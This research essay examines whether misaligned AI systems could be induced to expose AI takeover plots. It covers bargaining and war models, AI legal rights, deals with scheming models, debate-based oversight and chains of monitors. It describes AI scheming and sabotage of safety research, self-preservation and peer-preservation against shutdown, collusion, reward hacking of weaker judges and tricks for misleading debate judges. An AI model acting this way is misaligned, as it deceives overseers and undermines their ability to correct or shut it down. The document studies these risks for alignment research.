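Ruthenis replied that people could not make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither check nor enforce it, and that the AI would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful. This objection is stronger against a long partnership than against a single act of informing. If the AI hands over its evidence before people reward it, they don't have to trust it to keep a promise, though it has to trust them. But they would still have a misaligned AI, and they might have just promised it most of the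 universe.

An informer is also useless if people can't tell whether it is right, and Finnveden thought that beyond some level of capability they probably couldn't. Davidson imagined that the evidence might sometimes be simple, such as proof that a system had tried to steal a copy of itself. He recognised that clever plotters would expect this and choose plans too complicated for an informer to explain. But they would then have to give up many simple plans, so the threat of an informer could hinder a plot even if nobody informed.

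Kokotajlo mostly stayed out of the argument. He asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario showing how people might win this way. Finnveden said a story in which people made such deals might help persuade him.

### How many independent decisions there are

Suppose a plot has 1,000 members and each has a 1% chance of informing. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them informs is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. If they are all copies that make the same decision, the chance is 99%.

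The chance that at least one AI system informs on a plot depends on the number of separate decisions, which can be much smaller than the number of systems. If the plotters are ten models with 100 copies each, all copies of a model decide alike, and each model has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that none informs is about 90%. People would need 69 independent models for an even chance of at least one informer, and far fewer companies than that train the most capable models.

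Large groups of agents can be very uniform. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face were copies of one OpenAI model. *The Hugging Face Incident* notes that METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn people.

Copies of a model will not always make the same decisions. One may have instructions to audit a company's accounts while another has instructions to raise its profits, and they may learn about a plot at different times. Their decisions also depend on their goals. If their goal is to have as many star maps as possible, it should not matter to a copy which of them makes the maps, and it might accept being shut down to protect the plot. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, it has a reason to betray the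 others to save itself. Giving copies different jobs and information would probably make their decisions somewhat more varied, but it might not change a goal they all acquired in training.

Plotters can also keep the plot small, as in the case of the automated company that needs only four people to dump its poisonous waste. The AI critics Drexler proposes would force plotters to recruit more widely, because any critic outside the plot could expose it.

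When there are only a few models, making each more willing to inform helps far more than running extra copies. If five independent models each have a 1% chance of informing, the chance that at least one informs is about 5%. If each has a 30% chance, that rises to 83%. This figure would be lower if the models tended to fail together, as would the chance of getting at least one aligned model.

An AI that cared about people even a little might inform on other AIs without being paid. The first reply to Ruthenis's post argues that partly aligned systems would form a coalition around humanity, because some concern for people would be the main thing they had in common. The misaligned systems might then form their own coalition out of necessity. The reply compares the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and says the Allied governments were more aligned with their own citizens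 than the Axis governments were with theirs.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the importance of shared values than the reply suggests. The Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany, but it was a dictatorship that joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it. In the earlier terms, it was a trading partner and an accidental ally, yet it was still enormously valuable. The alliance broke down within a few years of victory, leaving the Western powers to live beside a former partner that controlled half of Europe.

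## Whether people and AI systems could make agreements that hold

An AI that exposes a plot has to trust people to reward it afterwards, and people have to trust an AI partner not to turn on them once it can. AI systems that plot together also have to trust each other's promises, but they cannot go to court if one is broken. Political scientists have studied a similar problem between countries, which sometimes fight ruinous wars even though a deal would have left both sides better off.

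### Why both sides should prefer a deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the *bargaining model of war* to AI. The model's premise is that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose people and a group of AI systems are competing for a stock of resources, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the resources to each side. Any split that gives each side at least 40% is at least as good for both as a war.

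More generally, if one side would win with probability p and a war would destroy a fraction d of the resources, that side should accept any share above

p(1 − d)

and the other side should be willing to let it have up to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The difference between these two shares is always d, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting. If one side could win without losing anything, there would be no such deals. Goldstein therefore limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human power, since a far more powerful system would have no more reason to negotiate with humans than a person has to negotiate with ants.

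People and AI systems may still fight if they disagree about who would win. If people think they have an 80% chance of winning and the AI systems put their own chance at 60%, people will insist on at least 64% of the resources and the AI systems on at least 48%. These add up to 112%, so no deal can satisfy both.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AI. There has never been a war of this kind, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. The scores themselves can be very uncertain, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Each side would also gain by exaggerating its strength. People who think of AI as a tool may not believe they could lose. If they are certain of winning, they will demand 80%, and no deal is possible with an AI that puts its own chance of winning above 25%.

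### Growing power and missing boundaries

Even if both sides agree about their chances of winning a war today, those chances may change. Suppose people would have a 90% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year. Suppose also that a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, and a war this year would give the winner what was left of both years' resources. Fighting now would give people an average of 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 years' worth of resources. If they waited, they could get at most all of this year's resources and 28% of next year's, which is the most a much stronger AI would give up to avoid a war. That comes to 1.28 years' worth, so people would do better to attack now.

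Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 75% in both years. Over the two years, people would get 1.5 instead of 1.44, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of 0.16. But next year the AI could get 72% by fighting, so it would have no reason to keep its promise to accept 25%. People can see this in advance, so the deal fails even though neither side has misjudged anything.

The ancient Greek historian Thucydides thought Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens. Goldstein also mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. Countries can sometimes adjust their bargains when power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps are more dangerous. AI may produce such jumps if abilities appear unexpectedly in training or if AI speeds up its own development. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, but METR's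 assessment of Anthropic indicates that they are growing faster than before.

Some agreements would change the balance of power between people and an AI. Agreeing to an off switch would make the AI easier to defeat, so people could then demand more of it, while an AI that people allowed to improve itself could demand more of them. Partial concessions would make this shift smaller but would not prevent it.

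Enemies who can't avoid a war may still be able to limit it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they do this with the help of *focal points*, choices so obvious that each side expects the other to make them without discussion. If people win a prize for all naming the same positive number, they tend to say 1. Armies have similarly stopped at coastlines and not used poison gas, each expecting the other to do the same. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is best for both sides, but each should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

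Many of these limits work because the two sides have similar things to lose. A government may spare its enemy's cities, hoping the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, biological weapons may not harm them, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of computers. Such matches might be hard to set, because an AI that keeps copies of itself elsewhere could recover from losing a data centre, but the people of a destroyed city could not recover.

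### Letting AI systems own property and make contracts

Another remedy is to make peace more valuable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. They propose this to keep humans safe, and their argument would apply even if AI systems had no feelings.

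They begin with a game that represents current law. An "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Each cell lists people's payoff first.

| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

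Whatever the other side does, attacking pays better. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although they could each have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein think companies do face this temptation. A company owns everything its AI produces, so it loses money whenever the AI works towards goals of its own. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The police and courts would support the company if the AI resisted. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

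A law against deleting AI systems helps the AI only by making people worse off. Suppose such a law transfers 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys them. The AI then gets 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people still get 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would work. Any transfer large enough to make the AI obey would leave people with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, and if they left it alone, it would do best to attack. AI systems would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that took so much from them.

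Trade can benefit both people and AI systems. For example, an AI whose goal was to find prime numbers could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce that contract, but a contract not to overthrow each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got from a successful attack.

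This makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AI systems become dangerous. At that stage people could still force the systems to work for nothing, so paying them would show that people were serious about cooperating.

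Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes violence between people less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with one another in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

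### Whether the rights would last and whether they would be safe

The figure of 1,667 trades was calculated as if an attacker always ended up with 5,000 in total, losing everything it had earned earlier. A real attacker might keep its earlier earnings, so only future trade would give it a reason to hold back. If each future trade were worth 1% less to it than the one before, all of them together would be worth only 300. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting the future would mean more trades were needed, but in this case no number would be enough. Future trades would be worth more than 5,000 in total only if their value fell by less than 0.06% from each trade to the next.

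Billions of rapid trades might meet that condition. But an AI would also have to care about the fairly distant future and expect people to respect its rights for that long. Salib and Goldstein note that foreign companies can own property in countries where they have no vote, and that governments rarely tax them into ruin because this would drive away useful trade. They give the Portuguese Inquisition as an exception. It seized the property of rich merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism, and foreigners became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The Inquisition gained from the seizures while others bore much of the cost. A government facing angry voters who had lost their jobs to AI might be tempted to do something similar, and Goldstein worries that leaders will use AI as a scapegoat.

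*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is more pessimistic about present conditions. Developers cannot see what their systems value, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no recourse if people break a deal. The right to sue would help with the last problem. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) likewise suggests that a stable legal status could give AI systems a reason to cooperate.

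Property rights could also make a misaligned AI more dangerous. The AI might sell vaccines for ten years, spend the money on weapons or better hardware, and attack when it could no longer lose. Salib and Goldstein answer that this matters only for moderately powerful AI systems, since people can control weaker ones and nobody can stop much stronger ones. They think war with moderately powerful systems is practically certain without these rights, so at worst the rights would delay it.

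This argument for granting AI systems rights depends heavily on war being nearly certain without those rights. If war is certain without rights and people would lose half the time, the risk of losing is 50%. If rights prevent an immediate war but bring a 40% chance that the AI grows strong enough to attack later, with a 95% chance of winning, the risk falls to 38%, so the rights are worth granting. But if the chance of war without rights was only 20%, the risk was 10%, and granting rights raises it to 38%.

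To reduce this danger, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also require AI systems to report how they use computing power, and would punish attempts to gain weapons or political influence. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes much stronger protections for AI systems. They would own their parameters and the computing power they need to exist, and nobody would be able to take these away. AI systems would then have less reason to fear people, but people would find it much harder to retrain or switch off a system whose goals they had misjudged.

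*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that most legal systems could already make AI a legal person but that none should do so at present, because companies could use AI's legal personhood to avoid blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Giving AI systems their own money would partly solve this, but a company could still give its riskiest work to an AI with very little. Chesterman prefers strict duties of oversight and a requirement to set money aside for possible harm. These would protect the pedestrian but would not give a misaligned AI any reason to cooperate.

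### What an informer would earn

A deal with an informer does not require decades of trade. A misaligned AI might, for example, be able to join a takeover with a 60% chance of success. If the takeover succeeded, there would be a 50% chance that the AI's partners would honour their agreement to give it 20% of all resources. People offer it 2% for exposing the plot, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that they will keep their promise.

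An AI's choice depends on how much it wants. One AI might value resources in proportion to their amount, so that having 20% of all resources is ten times as good as having 2%. Another might be fully satisfied with 1%.

| | Joining the takeover | Informing |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an AI that always wants more | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 |
| Chance of satisfying an AI that wants 1% | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 |

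The AI that always wants more joins the plot, while the one that needs only 1% informs on it. To win over the first, people would have to offer more than 7.5% of all resources. Alternatively, they could keep the original offer of 2% and improve their defences until the takeover had less than a 16% chance of success. Good security therefore makes a takeover harder and also reduces how much people must offer an AI to inform.

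The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result. The AI might do nothing, which could be best if it was content with its present position. The calculation assumes the AI gets nothing if the plot fails or people don't pay, but an AI that expected to be shut down anyway would have less to lose by joining than one that people treated well. Another plotter might inform first. People might not believe the AI's evidence, or might pay it and still fail to stop the others. Nobody today has the authority to promise 2% of all resources.

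### Deals with AI systems too weak to take over

If the takeover had only a 1% chance of success, joining would be worth 0.001 to the AI that always wants more, so people could make it a better offer with little more than 0.1%. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) builds on this idea. A *schemer* is an AI that pretends to cooperate while secretly working towards its own goals. An early schemer is one with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either by itself or through a successor that shares its goals.

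In Redwood's story, a company has automated all its software engineering by March 2028 with a misaligned model called CoCo-Q. CoCo-Q is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages safety research. The company never discovers this. In December it releases CoCo-R, a more capable model that is also misaligned, and AI eventually takes over. CoCo-Q gains little, because the company replaces it and its successor probably has different goals. CoCo-Q could have gained more by helping people.

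Redwood suggests that the company offer CoCo-Q a deal. CoCo-Q would stop its sabotage, show how it could deceive people, and reveal security flaws and any secret signals that copies of the model use to collude. In return, the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Once people had confirmed part of its help, the AI could spend some of the money on anything that wasn't harmful. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

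People have an advantage over CoCo-R in these negotiations because they already exist. CoCo-Q can agree terms with them, but it can only guess whether a future model would reward it. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for offering a schemer such deals is extremely strong if its wants may be limited, since satisfying them would take only a tiny fraction of all future resources.

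CoCo-Q would have to believe the offer, though. Companies sometimes train models on made-up documents to teach them false facts, and a model that knows this may suspect that the foundation is made up too. Negotiating is also risky for the AI. If it admits that it is misaligned and the talks then fail, people will remember what it said, but by default the AI will forget the conversation. Redwood suggests promising compensation for such admissions. It also thinks that keeping smaller promises now, including paying immediately for help that people can check, would make larger promises more believable.

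A reader of *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses another way to protect the AI. The company could tell every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned. A misaligned model could then discuss terms without revealing that it is misaligned, because an aligned model would say much the same.

False confessions are also a problem. Suppose one model in ten is a schemer, half of the schemers would accept a deal, and 5% of the other models would accept because they were confused or playing along. Only about 53% of the models that accepted would be schemers. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* recommends paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. It adds that researchers could use acceptance of a deal as a sign of scheming, then look for training methods that made it rarer. This would work only if schemers found the offer attractive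 and did not see it as a trap.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is less confident than Redwood that there will be much to trade. A safety group cannot promise to change how a company trains its models, and a company cannot promise a share of humanity's future. Governments might also object if a few employees negotiated with an AI those employees knew was misaligned. If AI improves very quickly, little time may pass between models weak enough for the company to control without a deal and models so strong that no offer the company can reasonably make will satisfy them.

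An AI that wants very little poses a stranger problem. If a company could satisfy such an AI for a few dollars, making it earn the money might be wrong. But once the company had given the AI what it wanted, the company would have nothing left to offer in exchange for help.

The post recommends starting with deals that both sides can complete quickly, such as paying a model to reveal how it deliberately did badly on a test. People can check the result by running the test again, and the AI doesn't have to wait years for its money. It's harder for people to check whether a model has kept a promise to give up plans to take over, so that promise should be worth much less to them.

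### Once people have nothing left to offer

All these deals depend on people being able to give an AI something it wants or take something away from it. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many think, because of *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of paid work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers even if its own robots would do the job better. Controlling the robots would use up chips that the AI wanted for something else, and human workers would not.

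They accept that the argument fails if the AI is short of something people need, such as energy, because it then has a reason to take the power stations and let people starve. Comparative advantage also shows only that some exchange is worthwhile, not that people could live on what they earned. After the tractor arrived, a horse could still pull a plough, but on most farms its work was no longer worth the cost of feeding it.

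Defeating a common enemy could make people unnecessary to their AI allies much sooner. In the earlier voting example, people would lose their bargaining power as soon as they helped one AI group destroy the other. They might do better to help weaken a dangerous AI but leave it strong enough to remain a rival, although living beside it for years would also risk war.

People could also keep a way to hurt their AI partner. Salib and Goldstein suggest an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI took over. This could badly harm an AI while leaving most ordinary computers working. The system would be much less useful once the AI had factories that people couldn't reach, and someone might trigger it by mistake before then.

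An AI system that became more powerful than humans might still keep its agreements with them because of how other AI systems would react. *Against Coercion* argues that AI systems would value legal rights as protection from one another, and an AI that robbed its human partners would show other AI systems that it might rob them too. A model that expected newer models to overtake it would have a further reason to support rules that protect the weak, much as workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. But pensioners can also vote, while people might have no say in rules that AI systems made for themselves.

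Redwood's foundation gives an early AI a reason to want people to survive, because the AI will get its money only if people are still in control. That reason disappears after the last payment, though by then much newer systems would probably be the greater danger. If people could no longer reward or hurt a powerful AI, and no other AI would defend them, the AI would keep its promise only if its own goals gave it a reason to. People would therefore be wise to ask an AI they trade with for help that stays useful after the partnership ends, such as more secure software or a reliable way to align the systems that come next.

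## Whether people could tell which AI to believe

An AI that exposes a plot helps people only if they believe it. Suppose the AI that runs a country's power grid and the AI that guards the grid's computers accuse each other of planning a blackout. Each has written a software update that it says will stop the other. The engineers have a day to choose one, but both are too long for them to read. Installing the wrong one may cause the blackout.

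Knowing which AI is more capable wouldn't help the engineers, because capability also makes a liar more convincing. Even though the AIs disagree, both could be lying, or the honest one could be mistaken. How much the engineers can find out depends on what each AI is claiming, because people can check some claims that they could never have worked out themselves.

### Claims that a weaker judge can check

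The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example. Nobody could read its 17 million lines, but the Lean checker accepted them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to test whether each step follows from basic rules of logic. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

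The kernel is far less capable than Claude and doesn't depend on Claude's honesty, because it rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it. People still have to check that the proved theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is much shorter than the proof.

Some security claims are nearly as easy to check. If an AI says that a certain input will crash the grid's software, engineers can try the input on a spare copy. The claim that no flaws remain is much harder to check, because people who find none may have looked in the wrong places. A proof can sometimes settle this claim too, and Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify software. But Buterin's caveat about specifying what people want still applies.

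Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, and often not even then. If an AI gives a 70% chance that its rival will attack this year, a year without an attack doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. People could score hundreds of its forecasts, but an AI planning one decisive lie would have good reason to be accurate until it told that lie.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people can accept an authority whose reasoning they don't follow if its directives serve them well. People can judge this from the authority's track record, but only if they can tell how well it has done. A patient can tell whether a drug stopped her headache, but not whether it added two years to her life.

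A plan for defending the grid involves most of these difficulties at once. It depends on how thousands of machines are connected, what their operators will do, and how an intelligent enemy will respond. Lean could confirm that the plan works if its assumptions are true, but it couldn't check whether those assumptions are true.

### What an AI may know but not report

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that predicts what security cameras will show and looks for plans that lead to good pictures. One plan might keep everyone safe, while another might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever happens. The AI may know which plan involves tampering, because it needs to know this to predict the pictures, but people who look only at the predicted pictures can't tell the plans apart.

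Information is *inaccessible* if people can't check it themselves and can't get an AI to report it just by training the AI on things they can check. Such training might teach one AI to say what it believes and another to say whatever its trainers will find most convincing. The two AIs give the same answers and earn the same rewards on questions whose answers the trainers can check. They differ only on questions the trainers can't check, which are the ones people most need an honest AI to answer.

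A second AI can make some of this information accessible, for example by telling people which camera cable to inspect so they can see the tampering for themselves. But it can't do this for everything it knows. An experienced nurse may correctly sense that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to point to anything that would convince a stranger, and an AI's knowledge may depend on patterns in far more data than any nurse has seen.

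### How debate works

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Training rewards each debater for winning. The hope is that lying will lose because a lie is easier to expose than to defend.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a long, complicated change to a program. A second AI says that one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by going through the calculation line by line. The second disputes a single line, which uses a standard library, and the first quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can now look up the version and decide which AI is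 right without understanding the rest of the program.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) presents a mathematical result showing that a judge can often reach the correct verdict after inspecting only a small part of what the debaters wrote, so judging even a large question can take little work.

Two AI systems that accuse each other have a reason to look for flaws in each other's claims. But if they are secretly working together, they can stage the quarrel and have the judge choose between two answers that suit both systems. Debate therefore needs both a good judge and conditions that make collusion difficult.

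### How well people judge debates between AI systems

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people as judges. The questions came from ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most non-experts, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

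The share of judges who chose the correct answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another group, where a single AI argued for one answer that was sometimes wrong, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, but it still finished about 9 points ahead of the single-AI group.

An earlier experiment used claims about COVID-19 and judges with mainstream or sceptical views. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser slightly lowered it. Both experiments suggest that people judge claims more accurately when they hear two opposed AI systems rather than one. But a judge who is right 58% of the time is not reliable enough to decide which AI should control a power grid.

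People might do better as a jury. When Carro and colleagues combined their judges' answers into group votes, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not raise accuracy further. In theory, if 101 jurors were each right 57.6% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

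Real jurors don't make independent mistakes, because an argument that misleads one person will often mislead another. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or repeated emphasis on an early piece of information. Among 369 people, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

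The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a weaker effect. But the study used today's models following simple instructions, and an AI that had practised on millions of conversations might find much better tricks. An honest AI could use some of them too, but then the judges would be rewarding persuasive skill rather than truth.

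A good record can also make an AI's mistakes harder to catch. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how hard it is to help people judge the output of an AI that they know is usually but not always right. After an AI ally has given 200 sound warnings, people may find it hard to question the next one, even if it is wrong or someone has tampered with the AI.

### Using a weaker AI as the judge

Human judges might be too slow for a fast conflict. People could instead use an older AI they trust to judge newer ones, which works in some cases. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models decide whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems correctly. In three of five pairings, adding an AI critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mainly because the judge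 approved fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the judge treated the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarise, and did less checking than it did without a critic. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. This is encouraging for people with little time, provided they use a critic's objection to decide what to test.

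Judges can also become less reliable as the systems they judge learn to produce answers they will approve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

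This success required a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers think training by debate will probably lead to fooling the judge unless the rules prevent it. They could see the problem because they had the correct answers to the mathematics problems, but people choosing between two defence plans would not have the correct answer.

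Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges than with human ones. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of seven AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed different models, but didn't help when all seven were copies of one model. In the single-model panels, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

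### Arguments too long to check

Even a careful judge can lose track of a long argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematical tests show that it has smaller prime factors, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that these factors exist picks some number X and makes two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which without finding a factor. The honest debater can tell the judge only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct proof.

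Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. They were more worried by debates people held on physics questions, such as how an iceberg behaves. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and it would look much like an honest one. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is faulty, a judge who checks 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding it.

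Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their version of debate, one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that it can't find the mistake itself, it can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, and it loses. They proved that an honest estimator can win on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses. They corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

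The method also rejects some true arguments. A plan that relies on 100 independent claims will work if each is certain, but will probably fail if each is only 99% likely. Few judges could tell 99% from 100%, so a judge can't safely accept an argument that depends on the difference. The prover can win only with an argument that still holds if the probabilities change slightly, such as one backed by many overlapping tests.

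Rejecting whatever an AI can't prove is sensible if the AI is asking for permission to do something risky, since people can simply refuse. It is less sensible if the AI is warning that an attack is under way, because ignoring a true warning could be as disastrous as believing a false one.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how far an AI can fall behind a stronger one and still oversee it. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other tries to stop it: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for harmful code hidden in programs, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

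They then calculated the results for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. The final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, the stronger of two players that far apart would win about ten of every eleven points. The chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for harmful code and 9.4% in the simulated escape. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

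Debate did best partly because more capable judges made better decisions and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. That may not hold for debaters far more capable than today's models, and the experiment assumed that the two debaters really opposed each other. A chain also fails if any one link fails.

Institutions may not make up for a failure of oversight. Rost argues that when the gap in ability is very large, safeguards that used to work separately begin to fail together, because they all depend on people understanding what the AI is doing. For example, a court can punish an AI's owner and a government can order a shutdown, but neither will act if nobody notices a problem. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor today's most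 capable models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Warnings that people could act on

A warning is safest to act on when people can test it themselves. For example, an AI might supply an input that crashes a program, point out the faulty step in a rival's proof, or give the address of a server that holds a stolen copy of a model. Such a warning is useful even from an AI that nobody trusts, such as a misaligned one that people might reward for exposing a plot. But the accuser must not be able to rig the test. An AI with access to the server could have put the stolen copy there itself.

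When there is no such test, how bad a mistake would be matters as much as how likely it is. Suppose giving the wrong AI control of the power grid would be ten times as bad as giving it to the right one would be good. The engineers should then hand over control only if they are more than 91% sure, and no group of human judges in these experiments came close to that. But suppose disconnecting the grid's computers from the internet for a day would cost $10 million and block the attack, which would otherwise do $1 billion of damage. Disconnecting them would be worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 1%.

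A hostile AI could exploit such caution. A hundred false alarms at $10 million each would cost as much as the attack, and people who had lived through fifty might ignore the next one. A false alarm could also persuade people to switch off the AI that was protecting them. People are safer with responses that would gain a lying accuser nothing. The engineers could refuse both updates, cut off both AI systems and run the grid by hand while they investigate, but only if they still know how.

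The hardest warning to use would be an AI's claim that a rival will win within 18 months unless people give the accuser command of the army. People couldn't check the forecast or easily take the army back, and an AI attempting a takeover would give the same warning as an honest ally. An honest ally would do better to start earlier with smaller warnings, pointing out flaws that people can confirm and fix one at a time. If it knew of a danger that it couldn't break down this way, people would probably be right to refuse it the army, even though the warning was true.

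## How AI systems have treated other AI systems and people

Arguments about whether an AI would choose to warn people about a plot mostly concern superintelligent systems that don't exist yet. But by late 2026, researchers had watched existing models choose whether to protect other AI systems, follow them, refuse to help them or report them.

The results are easy to misread because different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI that covers for another AI might be loyal to AI systems as a group. It might also be kind to anyone it has worked with, think it is following instructions, or need the other AI's help with its own task. Only group loyalty would give AI systems a lasting reason to side with one another against people.

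### Protecting another AI from shutdown

*Peer-preservation* is when an AI acts against its instructions to protect another AI from shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models for this behavior, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight showed it in some form, and the highest rate in any condition was 99%.

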